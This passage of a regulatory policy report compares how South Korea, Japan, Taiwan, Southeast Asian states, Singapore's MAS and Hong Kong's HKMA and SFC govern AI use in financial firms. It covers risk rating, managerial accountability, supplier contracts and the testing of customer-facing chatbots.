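It is less certain whether a particular loan model qualifies as high-impact. The use must be on the list, and the system must be able to significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Software that refuses applicants without human review seems to meet both conditions. A language model that only summarises bank statements for a credit officer is harder to classify, as it is under Indonesia's data protection law. The ministry has leaned towards a narrow reading. Around the time the Act took effect, its officials told the Korean press that almost no existing service apart from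 highly automated vehicles would qualify, because people still made the final decisions in other services. If that view holds, a lender can stay out of the high-impact category by keeping an officer in the process.

The penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (about US$21,000), according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. Companies can be fined for failing to notify users and, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), for failing to appoint a domestic representative, defying a corrective order or refusing an inspection. A lender with poor human oversight of a loan model could be fined only if it disobeyed a ministry order to improve.

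Even these fines are on hold. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft decree that fills in the Act's details, in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year (*Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*). Fines could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest, but the duties have applied since the Act took effect. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, the ministry is also generally deferring investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations.

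IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argued that the ministry had used the decree to neutralise the Act by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach. For banks, the delay in investigations matters more than the delay in fines. A fine of US$21,000 is trivial for a large bank, but an investigation could reveal that its loan model has been rejecting all applicants from a particular trade. The ministry says companies need time to learn a new law, and it has set up a help desk for them.

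South Korea's Financial Services Commission has its own AI guidelines, which it first issued in July 2021. It introduced a revised version on 18 June 2026, which took effect on 22 June. The guidelines are self-regulatory. Each firm decides how to apply them based on its resources, how it uses AI and how risky the service is, according to the Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026). Firms with high-impact AI must still follow the Act. The guidelines cover financial companies, fintechs and other businesses whose AI may affect financial transactions, according to MLex's *South Korea revises finance-sector AI guidelines to reflect new risks* (2026).

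Two of the seven principles directly concern customers. Firms should use AI in good faith and put consumers' interests first. They should also treat it, for now, as an aid under human supervision, and the person who supervises it has final responsibility for the decision. This second principle would rule out a loan model that refuses people on its own, which the Act permits under supervision. The voluntary principles are therefore stricter than the Act here, but a firm faces no penalty for departing from them.

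A researcher at a capital markets institute had already raised this weakness in March 2025, saying that most financial AI guidelines did not make clear what counted as a violation or what sanction would follow. The researcher added that they gave little guidance on withdrawing a faulty service and compensating the people it had harmed, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Capital Research Institute*. Libatique's *FSC sets human accountability standards for financial sector AI* reports that the 2026 revision left the guidelines voluntary, although the commission is considering binding rules. The Financial Security Institute, which supports the industry on security, has developed a way to evaluate financial AI for faults including hallucination. It planned pilots with financial firms in 2026 and a full launch in 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops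 Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026).

Korean customers get stronger protection from an older law, the Financial Consumer Protection Act, which has required firms since 2021 to recommend suitable products and explain them properly. A firm that fails to explain a product can lose up to half its income from the contracts concerned, which for a popular fund would far exceed 30 million won. Security rules have also limited what Korean financial firms could build. Firms had to keep their internal systems separate from the internet, which made it difficult to connect a chatbot to an outside model without special permission. The commission has been relaxing this requirement.

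### Japan: caution as a risk

Japan's AI Promotion Act of May 2025 created a government headquarters for AI and led to a national plan, but it contains no penalties for companies. The government's policy is to legislate only where firms' voluntary efforts are unlikely to be enough. The Financial Services Agency (FSA), which supervises banks, securities firms and insurers, has taken the same approach. It published an AI discussion paper in March 2025 and a revised version on 3 March 2026, and described the analysis in both as preliminary (FSA, *Publication of AI Discussion Paper (Version 1.1)*, 2026).

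The distinctive argument of Japan's Financial Services Agency (FSA) is that a financial firm can be too cautious about AI. The English summary of its *AI Discussion Paper Version 1.0* (2025) called this the "risk of not taking actions", and its *AI ディスカッションペーパー（第 1.1 版）* (2026) gives the full reasoning. Thirty years ago, slow connections and poor security made online finance almost unthinkable, yet the internet became one of the industry's core technologies. The FSA thinks AI may do the same. A firm that doesn't adopt it could fall so far behind that it can no longer offer good services in the medium to long term, which would also hurt its customers. Small institutions could gain the most, because a ready-trained model can relieve staff shortages without specialists to build it. The FSA therefore urges firms to control each use according to its risk and proceed, rather than wait until every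 problem is solved.

The FSA applies the same thinking to hallucination. People also make mistakes, so it doubts that firms should require AI never to be wrong. This is reasonable for the fee chatbot. If call-centre staff misquote one fee in 50 and the chatbot misquotes one in 100, customers are better off with the chatbot. But that comparison requires measuring both error rates, and the paper gives no figures for either.

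The FSA surveyed 130 Japanese firms, on a voluntary basis, in October and November 2024. More than nine in ten used AI of some kind, and over 70% of those let ordinary employees use generative AI widely. Most avoided showing customers a model's output unless a person had checked it, usually because of hallucination. This caution was fairly narrow and had a good reason behind it, so it is not obvious that the firms were too cautious. A bank that waits may gradually lose business, while a retired customer misled by a fund assistant loses savings. The FSA has not estimated how much customers lose when firms wait.

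Firms have since begun to offer customers generative AI services within tight limits, according to participants at a forum that the FSA ran from June to December 2025. In August 2025, one firm launched an avatar that uses generative AI to answer enquiries and handle procedures such as changes of address.

The FSA states that the paper is neither a guide to what supervisors will look for nor a list of steps that firms must take. But existing law applies whatever technology a firm uses, so a securities firm whose chatbot promises a guaranteed profit can break the same conduct rules as a salesperson who does so. The revised version collects safeguards that firms discussed at the forum. The Financial Services Agency's *Access FSA No.271* (2026) groups them into design and testing before launch, guidance and warnings to customers, monitoring after launch, and governance throughout. One safeguard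 was to start with clerical procedures and move to financial transactions only after gaining experience. Another was to check the figures for signs that the AI was steering customers towards particular products.

The FSA intends to draw on these examples when firms ask it for advice. Examples that a supervisor uses repeatedly in consultations tend to become expectations, so a Japanese bank would be unwise to treat them as optional.

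In return, the FSA aims to resolve problems through dialogue, so that its response does not "unduly discourage financial institutions from taking initiative" (Financial Services Agency, 2025). It also clarifies how existing rules apply. For example, securities firms worried that giving client conversations to a subsidiary that was building their AI system would break restrictions on sharing undisclosed information. The FSA replied that an existing exception for maintaining and managing computer systems includes development, provided that the firm prevents leaks from the department doing the work. Answers like this probably do more to encourage cautious firms than general statements of support. If the FSA finds a serious gap in the rules, it will first consider changing its principles and guidelines, although it has not ruled out legislation.

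### Taiwan: guidance under a new law

In October 2023, Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission set out six principles in *金融業運用人工智慧(AI)之核心原則與相關推動政策* (core principles and policies for the financial industry's use of AI). They cover governance and accountability, fairness, privacy and customers' interests, robustness and security, transparency and explainability, and sustainable development. On 20 June 2024, the commission issued more detailed guidelines that apply the principles across an AI system's life, from planning to monitoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines for AI applications in financial industry* recorded no amendment as of July 2026.

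The guidelines are non-binding administrative guidance. A firm may choose a cheaper method that controls the risk equally well, and a foreign bank's Taiwan branch may follow its group's rules for AI that the group supplies, as Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan Financial Supervisory Commission has published the Guidelines* explains. The commission expected industry associations to write their own rules and recommended that firms follow the guidelines until then.

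A bank often cannot see how an outside supplier trained its generative AI model or confirm that the results are fair. The principles still require the bank's own staff to manage the risks of what the model produces. This is easy when the model drafts replies for an employee to check, but much harder when the fee chatbot answers thousands of customers at night.

Taiwan's AI law may lead to firmer rules. The law took effect on 14 January 2026 and requires regulators to help their industries develop guidance based on AI risks, according to a Focus Taiwan (2026) report on broadcasting. In July 2026 the digital ministry published a framework for classifying AI risks, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026). Regulators must follow its procedure for identifying, assessing and responding to risks when they write AI management rules under the law. The framework is addressed to regulators, so it would affect banks only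 through rules the commission makes.

### Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines

Vietnam has the region's most direct general law on AI. The National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Under the law, providers classify their own AI systems as high, medium or low risk. The medium category includes systems that could mislead or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI, which could include a bank chatbot. Systems already operating in finance when the law took effect have 18 months to comply, until 1 September 2027, compared with 12 months in most other industries. Systems launched after 1 March 2026 do not get this extension.

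Thailand's central bank issued AI risk management guidelines in 2025 for the banks and other financial firms it supervises. One part covers governance and the other the development and security of AI systems. The guidelines draw on the same ideas as Singapore's FEAT principles. Firms should match human involvement to the risk, from having a person approve each decision to having one monitor the system and step in if needed. A bank could therefore let a chatbot answer questions about fees while a person monitors it, but would find it hard to justify the same arrangement for loan refusals.

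Malaysia's central bank, Bank Negara Malaysia, published a discussion paper on AI in the financial sector in August 2025 and invited comments. The paper created no duties for firms. It started from the position that existing requirements already apply to AI because they do not depend on the technology a firm uses. These include policy documents on technology risk and the fair treatment of consumers. Bank Negara marks each paragraph of such documents "S" for a binding standard or "G" for guidance, so Malaysian firms have much less doubt than firms elsewhere about what is binding.

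In 2025, the Philippine central bank, Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, was working on principles for the responsible use of AI by the firms it supervises. A 2022 consumer protection law already lets the central bank decide customers' claims of up to 10 million pesos against these firms and order them to pay. The law does not mention generative AI, but customers can use it to claim for money they lose because of a chatbot's mistake.

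### The documents compared

The most binding documents again come first.

| Document | Issuer and date | Firms covered | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Basic Act | South Korea's National Assembly, December 2024 | Companies in any industry that develop AI or offer services using it | Statute; fines on hold until at least January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence | Vietnam's National Assembly, December 2025 | Companies in any industry that develop, provide or deploy AI | Statute | 1 March 2026; 1 September 2027 for existing systems in finance |
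| Interim Measures on generative AI services | CAC and six other Chinese bodies, July 2023 | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Regulation | 15 August 2023 |
| Data security measures | NFRA, December 2024 | Chinese banks and insurers | Binding supervisory measures, partly on AI | December 2024 |
| Guiding Opinions on AI | NFRA, June 2026 | Chinese banks and insurers | Supervisory guidance | On issue |
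| AI risk management guidelines | Bank of Thailand, 2025 | Banks and other firms the central bank supervises | Guidelines | On issue |
| Guidelines on AI in the financial industry | Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, June 2024 | Financial institutions | Administrative guidance | On publication |
| Revised AI guidelines for finance | South Korea's Financial Services Commission, June 2026 | Financial companies, fintechs and some other businesses | Self-regulatory | 22 June 2026 |
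| AI discussion paper, version 1.1 | Japan's FSA, March 2026 | Written with all financial firms in mind | Discussion paper | None |
| Discussion paper on AI | Bank Negara Malaysia, August 2025 | Written with Malaysian financial firms in mind | Discussion paper | None |
| Proposed AI principles | Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, in preparation in 2025 | Firms the central bank supervises | Proposal | None until adopted |

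## Rating the risk of each use and deciding who is responsible

Nearly all of these documents leave it to firms to match their controls to the risk of each use of AI. To do that, a firm must know where it uses AI, how much harm each use could do and who must act when something goes wrong. MAS has described this work in more detail than most supervisors in Asia. It expects a firm to identify and inventory its uses of AI, rate the risk of each and apply controls in proportion to the rating.

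The sequence of identifying AI, recording it in an inventory and rating its risk draws heavily on what banks were already doing. In 2024 MAS reviewed how a group of banks managed AI, and in December it published its observations as *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024). The paper covers the three steps in that order, and the draft Guidelines of November 2025 extended them to every financial institution.

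### Finding the uses and listing them

A lender may not know about AI it did not commission, such as a summarising feature that a supplier added to the lender's document scanner, or a public chatbot where a credit officer has been pasting applicants' bank statements. MAS's draft therefore asked firms to set clear definitions and processes, backed by suitable systems, so that every department identifies AI in the same way.

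The Asia Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (ASIFMA), a trade body with about 150 member firms, sent MAS a 13-page response to the draft on 30 January 2026. ASIFMA (2026) supported MAS's aims and proportionate approach but objected to much of the detail. The association's members have an interest in light controls because they would pay for them, but they also know how the work is done.

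ASIFMA asked whether MAS expected firms to identify AI use through software that searches for it, signed declarations from staff, or a mix. The lender probably needs both. An officer who knows the public chatbot is forbidden will not declare using it, and software that detects the chatbot on the network may not show what the officer used it for.

The draft excluded some uses, such as summarising research papers, and required only basic policies from firms that had not built AI into their business processes. ASIFMA found the boundary unclear, with good reason. Summarising a research paper and summarising an applicant's bank statements are the same task for a language model, but only the second can lead to someone being refused a loan. ASIFMA suggested treating a tool as part of the business process if it can generate content for clients. That test would cover the fee chatbot and the refusal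 letter but not the loan summary, which only the credit officer reads. Elsewhere in its letter, ASIFMA used a better test that also covers AI relevant to a decision.

Once a firm has identified a use, it adds it to the inventory. A useful entry for the fee chatbot would list its purpose, the manager responsible for it, the supplier and version of the model, the documents it draws on, who receives the answers, the risk rating and the date of the last validation. When the supplier announces that it will retire a model, the bank can look up every service that depends on it. Without the inventory, staff would have to ask around, and might not learn that the fund assistant uses the model until a customer tells them.

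ASIFMA argued that requiring a full entry for every use, model, system and purchased feature would create an "immense operational burden" and discourage firms from adopting AI. It proposed full entries for higher-risk uses and a short form for the rest, as in firms' existing outsourcing registers. It also asked whether a firm must list AI agents separately if they run on the same system.

As a hypothetical example, if a large bank had 2,000 uses and each full entry took three hours, the first inventory would take 6,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. That is substantial work, but not immense for a bank with tens of thousands of staff. Keeping the list current could take even more time, since suppliers change their products constantly. ASIFMA's short form sensibly reduces the work, but the bank still needs a complete list because it cannot rate a use as low-risk without knowing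 about it.

Even a short entry should name the owner, the model, the purpose and the people who see the output, because uses change. Suppose a bank builds a tool that drafts answers about fees for its call-centre staff. If someone later connects it to the bank's customer app, the tool becomes customer-facing, but an out-of-date entry would leave it with the controls for an internal tool.

ASIFMA also asked MAS to let international groups keep one global or regional inventory. This would avoid duplicate records, especially when the same model serves several countries, but it works only if the Singapore office can quickly identify the uses that affect its own customers. There may be disagreement about which uses those are. ASIFMA asked whether the relevant uses were those that serve clients with accounts in Singapore, those that staff in Singapore operate, or those built into global platforms.

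### Impact, complexity and reliance

The draft Guidelines asked firms to rate each use on three factors. Impact is the harm that a failure could do to customers, the firm or others. Complexity is how hard the AI is to understand and predict, and how new it is to the firm. Reliance is how far the firm acts on the output without a person checking it or another method to fall back on.

The scores below, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), are illustrative. MAS did not assign them and does not tell firms to add them up. The last two rows cover older technologies for comparison.

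| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total | Total without complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee chatbot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Fund assistant that talks to customers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Fund assistant that briefs advisers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Loan summaries for a credit officer | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Simple credit score that refuses applicants automatically | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
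| Scripted menu of fees | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

With all three factors, the fee chatbot gets the same risk rating as the simple credit score, even though a chatbot mistake costs a few dollars and a credit score mistake loses someone a loan. Without complexity, the credit score correctly rates as high as the riskiest version of the fund assistant.

For this reason, most of ASIFMA's members opposed using complexity as a main factor. They pointed out that a simple model can be high-risk if it materially affects clients, while a complicated internal tool may be low-risk. They also thought that complexity would become a less useful measure as technology advanced, and would be of little use to a firm if every AI agent counted as complex. The table supports that last point for language models, since all four generative uses score 3 for complexity.

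But dropping complexity altogether would ignore its effect on how likely a mistake is and how easily it can slip past the bank's tests. Impact and reliance don't capture that effect. They are the same for the scripted menu and the fee chatbot, yet a tester can read every reply the menu can give, which is impossible with a language model.

ASIFMA's compromise was to let a model's technical features adjust a rating but not determine it. This is better than adding three equal scores. A firm can rank each use by impact and reliance, then use complexity to decide how much testing it needs at that rank. The credit score would then get senior attention because it can lead a lender to refuse someone credit, while the fee chatbot would get far more test questions than the menu it replaced.

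Xinhua's summary of the final Guidelines does not mention the three factors, so a firm that based its ratings on the draft should check them against the final text before the first deadline in October 2027.

Whatever factors go into it, a rating is only as accurate as the description of the use. The fee chatbot scores 1 for impact if customers ask about transfers, but it would deserve a 2 or more if they ask about the penalty for breaking a large fixed deposit. Reliance can also change while the software stays the same. A credit officer may check each loan summary against the bank statements in the first month and only glance at it by the sixth. Officially there is still a human in the loop, but the lender now relies on the model almost entirely. The lender could detect this by recording how often officers open the original statements and how often they disagree with the summary.

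ASIFMA was also right that the draft should not use "model", "system" and "use case" interchangeably. A bank may run the fee chatbot, the fund assistant and the loan summaries on one supplier's model. If it gave that model a single rating, it would have to apply the same controls to all three uses, and these would be either too strict for the chatbot or too loose for the fund assistant.

Hong Kong's SFC removes some of this discretion. Its 2024 circular treats the use of a language model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk, so a broker cannot rate its fund assistant as medium-risk. ASIFMA asked MAS whether AI used in regulated activities would likewise count as high-risk automatically. A fixed category is crude, since it may group a modest research tool with a robo-adviser, but it stops firms from justifying whatever rating suits them.

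The rating determines the controls. A bank might let the team that runs the fee chatbot test it against the current fee schedule and review a sample of answers each week. For the fund assistant, it could require approval from people outside the team before release and whenever the model changes. ASIFMA complained that the draft did not consistently scale its later controls to the ratings. For example, it thought firms should not have to document their choice of model for a low-risk use. It also asked when MAS expected a "kill switch" that disables a system at once, and when a firm could instead limit or redirect traffic. Sending customers to the published fee page would usually be enough for the fee chatbot, but the bank would want to switch off a fund assistant that started recommending unsuitable products.

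### What boards, managers and control functions do

The board's main job is to set the firm's risk appetite, meaning the kinds and amounts of risk it is willing to take. According to Tan, the final Guidelines expect the board and senior management to provide effective oversight with clear accountabilities, which includes setting a clear risk appetite, frameworks, policies and procedures. For the fee chatbot, a board might accept one wrong answer in 1,000 about transfer fees if the bank refunds the difference, but allow no automated answers about the cost of ending a mortgage early.

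Senior managers have to make those limits work. They give each use an owner, pay for the people who test it and decide whether it is ready to launch. They also have to make sure problems are reported to someone who can act on them. If the chatbot's error rate rises to one in 100 after a model update, its owner should know within days and have the authority to suspend it.

Control functions are a firm's internal departments that check the business. Banks commonly arrange them as "three lines of defence". The team that runs the AI manages its risks day to day, risk and compliance staff set standards and challenge the team, and internal auditors examine whether the arrangement works. ASIFMA wanted MAS to let firms use this system for AI as they do for other risks, and asked which control function should be in charge of identifying AI.

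The risk department's challenge matters most when a firm rates the risk of each use. A team that has spent a year building a fund assistant, and has promised to launch it in June, has a strong incentive to call it medium-risk. If the risk department can only comment, the team's rating will probably stand, so the department needs the power to raise the rating and delay the launch.

ASIFMA thought the draft gave boards too many detailed tasks. It believed a board should set the tone, strategy and risk appetite, and leave implementation and daily oversight to its committees and to senior managers. Most boards work this way, and directors who meet a few times a year can't usefully review a chatbot's instructions. But a board that delegates the work still needs regular figures on serious errors, complaints and overdue tests to know whether managers are staying within its limits. ASIFMA accepted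 that directors need training or suitable knowledge of AI to do their part.

ASIFMA objected more strongly to the cross-functional AI committee that the draft asked a firm to set up if its overall exposure to AI risk was material. It said most firms already had risk or cybersecurity committees, or senior risk officers, that could do the job. It also wanted international groups to be free to use a global or regional committee, and to appoint a senior risk officer based outside Singapore.

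The first part of this argument is persuasive, because a new committee with the same members as the old one would mostly add meetings. But an existing committee may lack some of the expertise it needs. A cybersecurity committee, for example, knows how to keep intruders away from the fund assistant but may include nobody who understands suitability. The case for moving oversight abroad is weaker. A committee in London may know the model well but not know that customers in Singapore have been complaining about it, or that its answers go wrong when people mix English with Malay or Mandarin. A regional committee could handle the oversight if it included someone from the Singapore business who could stop a launch there.

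Tan says the final expectation concerns effective oversight and clear accountability. An existing committee could provide both, but a firm that uses AI heavily would still have to show that the committee spends enough time on it.

MAS did change its timetable. ASIFMA had accepted a 12-month transition if MAS provided checklists and templates, but also suggested a longer or phased one, with extra time for inventories, life cycle controls and supplier oversight. The final two-stage timetable gives firms extra time for life cycle controls but apparently not for inventories, which the draft treated as part of a firm's risk management systems. The March 2026 industry toolkit provided some of the practical help. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) describes it as covering traditional, generative and agentic AI.

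### From the firm to a named manager

A firm can spread responsibility so widely that nobody feels responsible. If the fund assistant misleads customers for a year, the technology department may blame the investment team's instructions, the investment team may blame the model, and the risk department may point out that it only advised. Singapore and Hong Kong both have rules or guidelines, written before generative AI, that make it harder for everyone to avoid responsibility in this way.

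Singapore's Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct took effect in September 2021. MAS expects a firm to identify the senior managers responsible for its core functions, such as risk, technology and each main line of business. Those managers should be fit for their roles, and the firm should hold them responsible for the conduct of the business and staff under them. MAS does not normally expect firms with fewer than 50 people to follow the detailed guidance, but these firms should still achieve the same outcomes.

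The core functions do not include a head of AI. For the fund assistant, the head of wealth management would answer for the advice, the head of technology for the system and the chief risk officer for the framework behind its rating. This division makes sense as long as the firm writes it down before anything goes wrong. The inventory can help, because if an entry names an owner, inspectors can start by asking that person what they knew about the assistant's mistakes, when they knew it and what they did.

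MAS can also go further than these guidelines. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2022, it can prohibit a person it does not consider fit and proper from holding a range of roles in the financial industry. It would be unlikely to use that power over one bad model, but much more likely to use it against a manager who knew that the assistant was recommending unsuitable funds and hid the reports.

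Hong Kong's SFC has a more direct system for brokers. Since 2017 it has required every licensed corporation to name a manager-in-charge for each of eight core functions, including overall management, the main business lines, risk management, information technology and compliance. In a small firm, one person may cover several functions. The Securities and Futures Ordinance lets the SFC discipline both a licensed firm and the people involved in managing its business. If a broker released a fund assistant without proper testing, the SFC could identify the managers in charge of the business line and of technology and, in a serious case, reprimand, fine or ban them.

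At Hong Kong banks, the HKMA must approve the directors and chief executive, and it expects the bank to make sure that its other managers are fit and proper. The SFC can discipline the people who manage a bank's securities business, so its powers could apply to the fund assistant but not to the fee chatbot. For the chatbot, the HKMA would deal mainly with the bank itself and the people whose appointments it approves. A manager at a broker may therefore face a clearer personal risk from a mishandled chatbot than a manager in the same job at a bank.

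The HKMA nevertheless holds banks' directors and senior managers accountable for decisions driven by AI. It stressed this in November 2019, when it sent banks' chief executives 12 principles for AI, as reported in Asian Private Banker's *HKMA stresses senior management accountability for AI-driven decisions*. The 2024 circular on generative AI took the same position on boards, according to Shen, in *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks*. At the Asian Financial Forum in 2026, the HKMA's head of enforcement, Raymond Chan, noted that AI now sometimes made decisions as well as assisting with them. He said the HKMA would never accept the excuse that the machine had caused a fault in a bank's internal controls (The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026)).

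### Hong Kong's three headings

On 15 October 2026 the HKMA consolidated its approach to AI in a framework called ART, which stands for accountability, resilience and trust. The framework also covers AI agents. Banks already had duties under all three headings, and those duties show what the terms mean in practice.

Chan defended the principle of accountability, under which a bank's directors and senior managers answer for what its AI does, even when the bank bought the AI from someone else. The 12 principles of 2019 also required banks to have enough expertise, validate their models and keep records that auditors could follow. Without such records, a bank that accepts responsibility for a wrong answer can't find out how it happened.

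Resilience means that a bank can keep serving its customers when something fails. The HKMA had already asked banks to identify their most important services and test how they would cope with severe disruption. In *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond*, the HKMA planned to move after May 2026 from fixing the weaknesses these exercises had exposed to maintaining and improving resilience as part of normal business. For the fee chatbot, resilience might mean that the bank can send customers to call-centre staff if the model's supplier has an outage. But a bank whose chatbot has answered 50,000 questions a month may no longer employ enough people to take the calls.

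Trust concerns the customer, whose protection the HKMA's 2019 principles already addressed. Customers need to know when they are dealing with AI and to have some reason to believe that it treats them fairly and protects what they type.

None of this provides a formula for rating a use. The HKMA's *Keynote Speech at “Risk & Compliance Re-imagined” Seminar* (2025) described the regulator's supervision as "risk-based" and "technology-neutral". In practice, a loan model needs stronger controls than a chatbot that answers questions about fees, whether the loan model is a language model or a simple score. ASIFMA cited Hong Kong as an example for MAS because Hong Kong's supervisors looked at an application's overall risk instead of relying on fixed categories. That description is fair for the HKMA but less so for the SFC, which labels investment advice as high-risk.

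### When the model belongs to someone else

Banks that buy their language models often do so through a software company that has built a chatbot on another company's model. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that firms will be accountable for AI used in the services they deliver, including AI that others develop, operate or provide. In India, SEBI imposes much the same responsibility by regulation.

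The word "operate" is significant because ASIFMA had asked MAS to limit the Guidelines to AI that a firm buys as AI, and to leave out AI that a supplier uses in its own work. ASIFMA warned that nearly every supplier would soon use some AI, and argued that a firm should not have to apply life cycle controls to a system it neither configures nor manages. MAS still kept firms accountable for AI that others run, so a bank that hires a call-centre company is responsible if the company's software gives a customer the wrong fee.

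That is right from the customer's point of view, since the customer chose the bank and has probably never heard of the call-centre company. But ASIFMA's worry about the controls is also reasonable, because a bank cannot inspect every supplier's code, and trying to do so for the firm that schedules its office cleaning would waste effort. The bank can instead ask each supplier whether AI affects what customers are told or how the bank makes decisions about them, and concentrate on the suppliers that say yes.

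ASIFMA also argued that suppliers should be accountable for the parts they control. But MAS licenses financial firms, not model developers, so in most cases it can influence developers only through the firms that buy from them. A bank can hold a supplier to account by contract while remaining fully responsible to its customers and to MAS. How well this works depends on what information the supplier will share with the bank and which contract terms it will accept.

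Before buying, a bank can usually read the supplier's own account of what the model is for, how it performed in tests and where it is weak. It will learn much less about the training data, and may not be able to find out whether this included many bank statements from market traders, or how much of it was in Tamil or Cantonese. The general tests that suppliers publish also give little evidence of how well the model will answer questions about a particular bank's fees.

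In its draft, MAS expected firms to make up for inadequate disclosure with their own "compensatory testing". ASIFMA asked how MAS would define "inadequate", particularly for commercial and open-source models. For most customer-facing uses, the definition may matter less than it seems, because a bank can learn a lot from outputs alone. It can put 1,000 past questions about fees to the chatbot and compare the answers with its fee schedule. It can give the loan model pairs of bank statements that differ only in the applicant's trade and check whether the summaries are harsher for some trades. These tests don't always show why a model makes a mistake, and they find only the problems the bank thought to look for.

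A contract can secure some of the rest. Business customers of the large model companies can commonly get a promise that the supplier will not train on their data, security certificates, commitments on how long it stores the data, and notice before it retires a version. Some can keep using a fixed version for a period, which gives a bank time to test the next one. Suppliers are far less willing to guarantee correct answers, and they often cap their liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. If a broker pays US$200,000 a year for a model that contributes to US$5 million of unsuitable investments, such a cap would leave the broker with at least US$4.8 million of the loss.

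ASIFMA reported that firms were concerned about frequent, unannounced changes to suppliers' AI products. It wanted firms' duty to obtain notice of changes to focus on general-purpose AI companies they contract with directly, rather than on every vendor that might add an AI feature. This would reduce paperwork but leave out a common arrangement, in which a bank has a contract only with the company that built its chatbot. That company may switch from one developer's model to another's to save money. The bank needs the vendor to report such changes, and it should regularly retest some of the chatbot's answers in case the vendor forgets.

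ASIFMA also objected that banks already assess how much damage the failure of an outsourced service could do, so a separate AI rating would duplicate the work. The two assessments overlap, but they tend to cover different failures. An outsourcing review works well for outages and data leaks. If a chatbot goes down, customers can telephone, so the bank may reasonably decide that the service is not critical. But a chatbot can run for months without an outage while giving the wrong fee, and an assessment designed around outages could miss that. A firm could cover both kinds of failure in one review, as ASIFMA wanted, if it added questions about wrong answers.

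The HKMA's priorities say it also plans to guide banks on applying new principles for managing third-party risk. The principles come from the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Common standards could strengthen banks' position with suppliers, because a supplier that refuses one bank's request for information may find it harder to refuse all of them.

Small firms will still have less bargaining power than large ones. A large bank can negotiate its own terms and send engineers to question the supplier, while a broker with 20 staff usually has to accept the standard contract. MAS's proportionate approach reduces what the broker must do if its use is low-risk, but a fund assistant is high-risk however small the firm. If the broker cannot get enough information or test the assistant properly, it can restrict the assistant to quoting approved documents, have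 an adviser check every recommendation, or not offer it.

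## Testing and monitoring what the model says

A firm of any size that buys a language model has to test for itself how well the model answers its own customers. For example, a bank preparing a chatbot to answer questions about fees in Singapore and Hong Kong must decide what to test, how many questions to ask, and what to do if the supplier later changes the model. MAS and the HKMA both expect the bank to do this work but let it choose most of the method.

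MAS counts testing and monitoring among the life cycle controls, which firms have until October 2028 to meet. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026) summarises the draft Guidelines as calling for "relevant evaluation and testing that is proportionate to the assessed risk materiality". According to Sanganeria's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), the draft covered tests of generative AI for hallucination, harmful output, bias and leaks of confidential data. The draft also covered red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, monitoring after release, and records that let someone else repeat the tests.

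The HKMA's 12 principles of 2019 call for rigorous validation before a bank uses a model and regular reviews afterwards. Its 2024 circular asks banks to properly validate the generative models behind customer-facing services but doesn't specify how.

Industry groups have supplied more of the practical detail. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* explains that the MindForge toolkit of March 2026 includes case studies from financial firms. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* describes the toolkit's Executive Handbook, which is for firms at different stages of adopting AI and which the consortium meant to accompany MAS's proposed Guidelines. On 24 March, a committee of the Association of Banks in Singapore published its own *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking*, with a spreadsheet of controls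 arranged by life-cycle stage. The banks' case studies are about extracting data from documents and writing code, so a bank has to adapt the advice before using it on a chatbot. Customers may be less likely to notice a wrong fee than employees are to notice a wrong figure in an extracted document, because customers may have nothing to compare the fee with.

Both publications came out more than six months before MAS issued the final Guidelines. Although MAS released the toolkit, both are advice from the industry, so a bank does not have to follow them.

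MAS saw banks doing much of this work before it set any expectations for it. In its 2024 review, MAS found that banks tested their models for robustness, checked them again just before release, monitored them afterwards and had procedures for approving changes. But those banks mostly used generative AI to help their own staff and seldom let it answer customers directly, so the review is better evidence of how banks test credit-scoring models than of how they test chatbots.

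### Deciding what the chatbot may answer

In its 2024 circular, the HKMA asked banks to clearly define the scope of a customer-facing application so that nobody uses it for purposes the bank did not intend. The bank might let the fee chatbot answer questions about transfer charges, account fees and replacement cards, but not about investments, loan decisions or tax.

Some questions are hard to classify. "Should I break my fixed deposit?" involves a fee, but the answer also depends on what the customer needs the money for and where else it could go. The bank might let the chatbot explain how the penalty is calculated and pass the rest of the question to an employee. The bank should write down rules like this before testing starts, because otherwise two testers could mark the same answer differently.

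For each permitted topic, the bank also needs a document that gives the correct answer and someone to keep it up to date. Without such a document, testers would have no reliable way to mark the answers, so the bank should take the topic off the list.

### Writing questions and marking answers

Call-centre records are probably the best source of test questions, once the bank has removed names and account numbers. Real customers misspell words, leave out details and ask two things at once. Questions the project team makes up tend to be neater and use the same terms as the bank's documents, which makes it easier for the search program to find the right passage. The team should still add some rare questions where a wrong answer could cost a customer a lot of money.

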